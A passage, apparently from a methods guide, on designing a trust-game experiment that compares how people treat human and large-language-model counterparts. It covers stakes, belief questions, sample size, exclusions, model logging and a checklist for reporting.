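The researchers pay every decision in full. Each player starts with £2, which is about 13 minutes' pay at £9 an hour, and the study takes about eight minutes. The £2 is also 20 times what Samson and Zaleskiewicz's participants had to divide. If first players send half their money on average, each pair earns £6 and the 800 pairs earn £4,800. Participation fees of £1.20 for all 1,600 people add £1,920. If each player started with £20 instead, the pairs would earn £48,000.

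A £2 stake is large enough for a participant to notice, but a study that uses it can't show whether people would treat the model the same way with a week's wages at risk.

#### Beliefs

Right after choosing how much to send, and before learning the outcome, first players answer three questions:

- How much would come back if you sent £1? An answer within 20 pence of the truth earns 20 pence.
- How likely is it that the decision was made as we described, from 0 to 100%?
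- How likely is it that another participant keeps the rest of the money?

The researchers first ask every first player what return they expect on £1, so they can compare people who sent different amounts, including nothing. They can check the answers because they have already recorded what every Player B, or the model, would return for £1. If first players send less to the model than to people but expect the same return from both, lower expectations are unlikely to be the reason.

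The other two questions are the same in both groups and carry no reward, because offering money for the right answer might suggest that the instructions were a trick. Without a reward, participants have less reason to answer carefully. All three questions come after the decision so that they cannot influence it, though some participants may then give answers that justify what they decided.

#### Sample size and exclusions

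The study has 400 first players in each group, giving it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.2 standard deviations. This is a realistic target because the gap between humans and AIs in Samson and Zaleskiewicz's study was about that size, judging by their test statistic. With 400 people in total, their study had only about an even chance of detecting it. If the same proportional gap appeared here, first players would send the model about 14 pence less. Detecting a gap half as large would take four times as many people.

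*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) planned for 490 people in each of three groups because it tested several differences and needed a stricter threshold for each. The study recruited extra people in case some were inattentive, and excluded 2.8%.

In the trust game, the researchers exclude people who fail the quiz twice before random assignment. Afterwards they keep everyone who makes a decision, including doubters and careless participants. The exclusions therefore cannot create a gap between conditions, though keeping these participants may make the measured gap slightly too small. Samson and Zaleskiewicz instead asked participants how well they understood the rules, and the average answer was 6.5 out of 7. A quiz is better because people who have misunderstood a rule often don't know it.

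Researchers should preregister the sample size, exclusions and main comparison. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) includes a preregistration template. Researchers should also report which country the participants come from, since Karpus and colleagues found a large penalty for AI counterparts in the United States and no clear one in Japan.

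#### The model

The prompt is the text that the human Player Bs read, plus a line about how to format the answer. It doesn't include an instruction to maximise earnings, because participants would then need to know about that instruction. There is also some evidence that such an instruction makes models behave less like people. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (2025) describes an ultimatum game in which models came closer to human results when the prompt stated what the money was worth and did not tell them to maximise profit.

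The researchers ask the model once for each of its 400 Player Bs, in a new conversation each time and with its memory switched off, so that no answer affects the next. If an answer is unusable, they ask again and report how often this happened. They save every reply and use the *GUIDE-LLM* form to record:

- the provider, the exact version and the dates of use
- how they reached the model, since the same model can behave differently in an app and through a programming interface
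- the randomness and reasoning settings, where the provider allows researchers to choose them
- the full prompt, any standing instructions and any changes they made after testing.

This takes little time. The company may still withdraw the model, but that would do less damage here than in most studies because first players choose before they see its answers.

Before recruiting anyone, the researchers have botex play through the study to find programming errors, as WU Vienna's *AI in Experimental and Survey Research Guide* recommends. They also need a small pilot with people, because a model cannot show whether people will believe the instructions.

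### A short checklist

Many studies break these rules, although few researchers would object to them. For example, most of the experiments reviewed in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* did not explain the machine's earnings.

- Publish the exact instructions for every group, and the exact prompt for every model.
- Tell participants who receives the counterpart's earnings, and make the payment.
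- Measure what participants in every group believe about the counterpart and its earnings.
- Report the money at stake in each decision, and how many of the decisions count towards pay.
- Record the model's version and settings, and save its replies.
- Preregister the sample size and exclusions.

Researchers still disagree about these:

- Never give participants a false label. Most economists accept this rule, but many psychologists would allow exceptions. In a recent trust game, *Effects of maximum and minimum offers on reciprocity and trust perceptions*, participants thought they were playing with other Prolific users. Their partners were programs, and the researchers added fake loading screens and random delays to make them convincing.
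- Use high stakes. Larger sums might change the size of the machine penalty, but they can cost more than the rest of the study.
- Publish full transcripts of conversations with the model. This helps others check what the model said, but participants may have revealed private information. The proposal fell one vote short of the core GUIDE-LLM list.
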